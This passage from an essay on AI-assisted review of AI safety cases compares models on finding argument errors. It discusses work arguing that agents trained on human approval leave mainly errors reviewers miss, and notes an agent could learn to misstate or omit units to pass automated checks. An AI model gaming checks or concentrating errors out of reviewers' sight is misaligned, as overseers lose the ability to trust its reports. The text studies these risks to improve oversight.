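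| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 1.85 | 3.40 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o | 3.30 | 2.15 | 2.90 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.70 | 3.20 | 3.95 | 3.55 |

All four models were most useful on structural errors, such as circular arguments, unsupported claims and duplicate labels. In the safety case for a pain-relief pump, GPT-4.1 found all five duplicate labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that the two claims labelled G3 in the same case both lacked support, but one of them was supported.

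These cases were written in a formal notation, so an ordinary program could find every duplicate label and unsupported claim in them without confusing the two claims labelled G3. A language model is more useful for structural checks when the argument is in plain prose. Current models would probably do better than these four on every criterion, but Yu and colleagues' method would still not show how many real faults the models missed.

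### From mathematics to safety arguments

Nobody appears to have published a study that trains a critic on mathematical errors and tests it on safety arguments. The nearest evidence is on transfer between academic subjects, where verifiers trained on mathematics helped much less in law than in science. In a safety case, noticing that a rate lacks a unit is close to checking a calculation, while deciding whether human employees are a fair comparison for AI systems is closer to judging a legal argument.

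Reviewers often disagree, so such a study would be difficult if it relied on people to judge each objection. A researcher could avoid much of this problem by pairing a sound passage from a safety case with a copy that contains one known fault, such as a daily rate compared with a yearly limit, a baseline of zero incidents, or a deleted reason for treating two filters as independent. A critic trained on mathematics would probably do best on the first two faults. The third would test whether the critic had also learned to look for missing premises.

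### Errors that reviewers miss

Some researchers hope to use AI agents for much of the research on making later AI systems safe, including the safety cases. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that this could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

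Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about behaviour in real use. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

Suppose an agent's report contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 that are easy to see and 10% of the 20 that are hard to see, so they catch 74 and miss 26. Now suppose training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, which leaves 8 easy errors and 18 hard ones. Reviewers now catch about 9 of the 26 remaining errors, or 35%, and miss 17.

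The report has improved, with 17 missed errors instead of 26, but people may trust it too much. Someone who assumes that reviewers still catch 74% of errors would see 9 caught and estimate that only about 3 remain. Concentrating errors where reviewers miss them doesn't by itself make a report worse, but it makes a clean review much weaker evidence that the report is sound. Bowkis and colleagues raise other concerns, including that agents may make mistakes unlike those of people, and that there may be far more research to review.

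They also worry about combining results, because agents that share the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. Ten studies that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Counting these studies as independent repeats the two-filter mistake, and it can ruin an assessment even if every study is right within its stated uncertainty.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is a partial counterexample. In it, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce known problems such as deception and flattery. Benchmarks chosen in advance measured whether a method worked, so the result didn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. This shows that some safety research has clear standards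 of success. Bowkis and colleagues would probably agree, since their concern is how to judge what such benchmarks imply for real use.

Another reply is that checks that take little effort still remove some errors and leave reviewers more time for the rest. If 5 of the 18 hard errors in the example were unit errors, a program could find all 5, while reviewers would probably find none or one. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can't replace human reviewers but can speed up their work, though they didn't measure any time saved.

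The review of Google DeepMind's safety case also partly supports this reply. Many of the reviewers' concerns were apparent to at least one of them after a first reading. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending time reconstructing it. If Google DeepMind had run a check for undefined terms and missing justifications before publication, the reviewers could have spent more of their four person-months on questions such as whether the stealth premise was true.

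Checks that take little effort to run can lose their value if developers also use them as rewards. An agent could learn to misstate units, or to omit them so that a program that skips unlabelled quantities finds no errors. Readers could also become too confident in an argument that passes every check of its units and divisors, as the one about two filters does.

An experiment could measure both the benefit and this risk. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about its author's own paper, describes a proposal to give safety researchers flawed AI outputs without warning and see whether they catch the flaws. The author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but a similar test might. Half of the researchers could also receive the results of a unit and structure check. Comparing the two groups would show whether researchers who see the results find more of the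 flaws the check missed or stop looking sooner.
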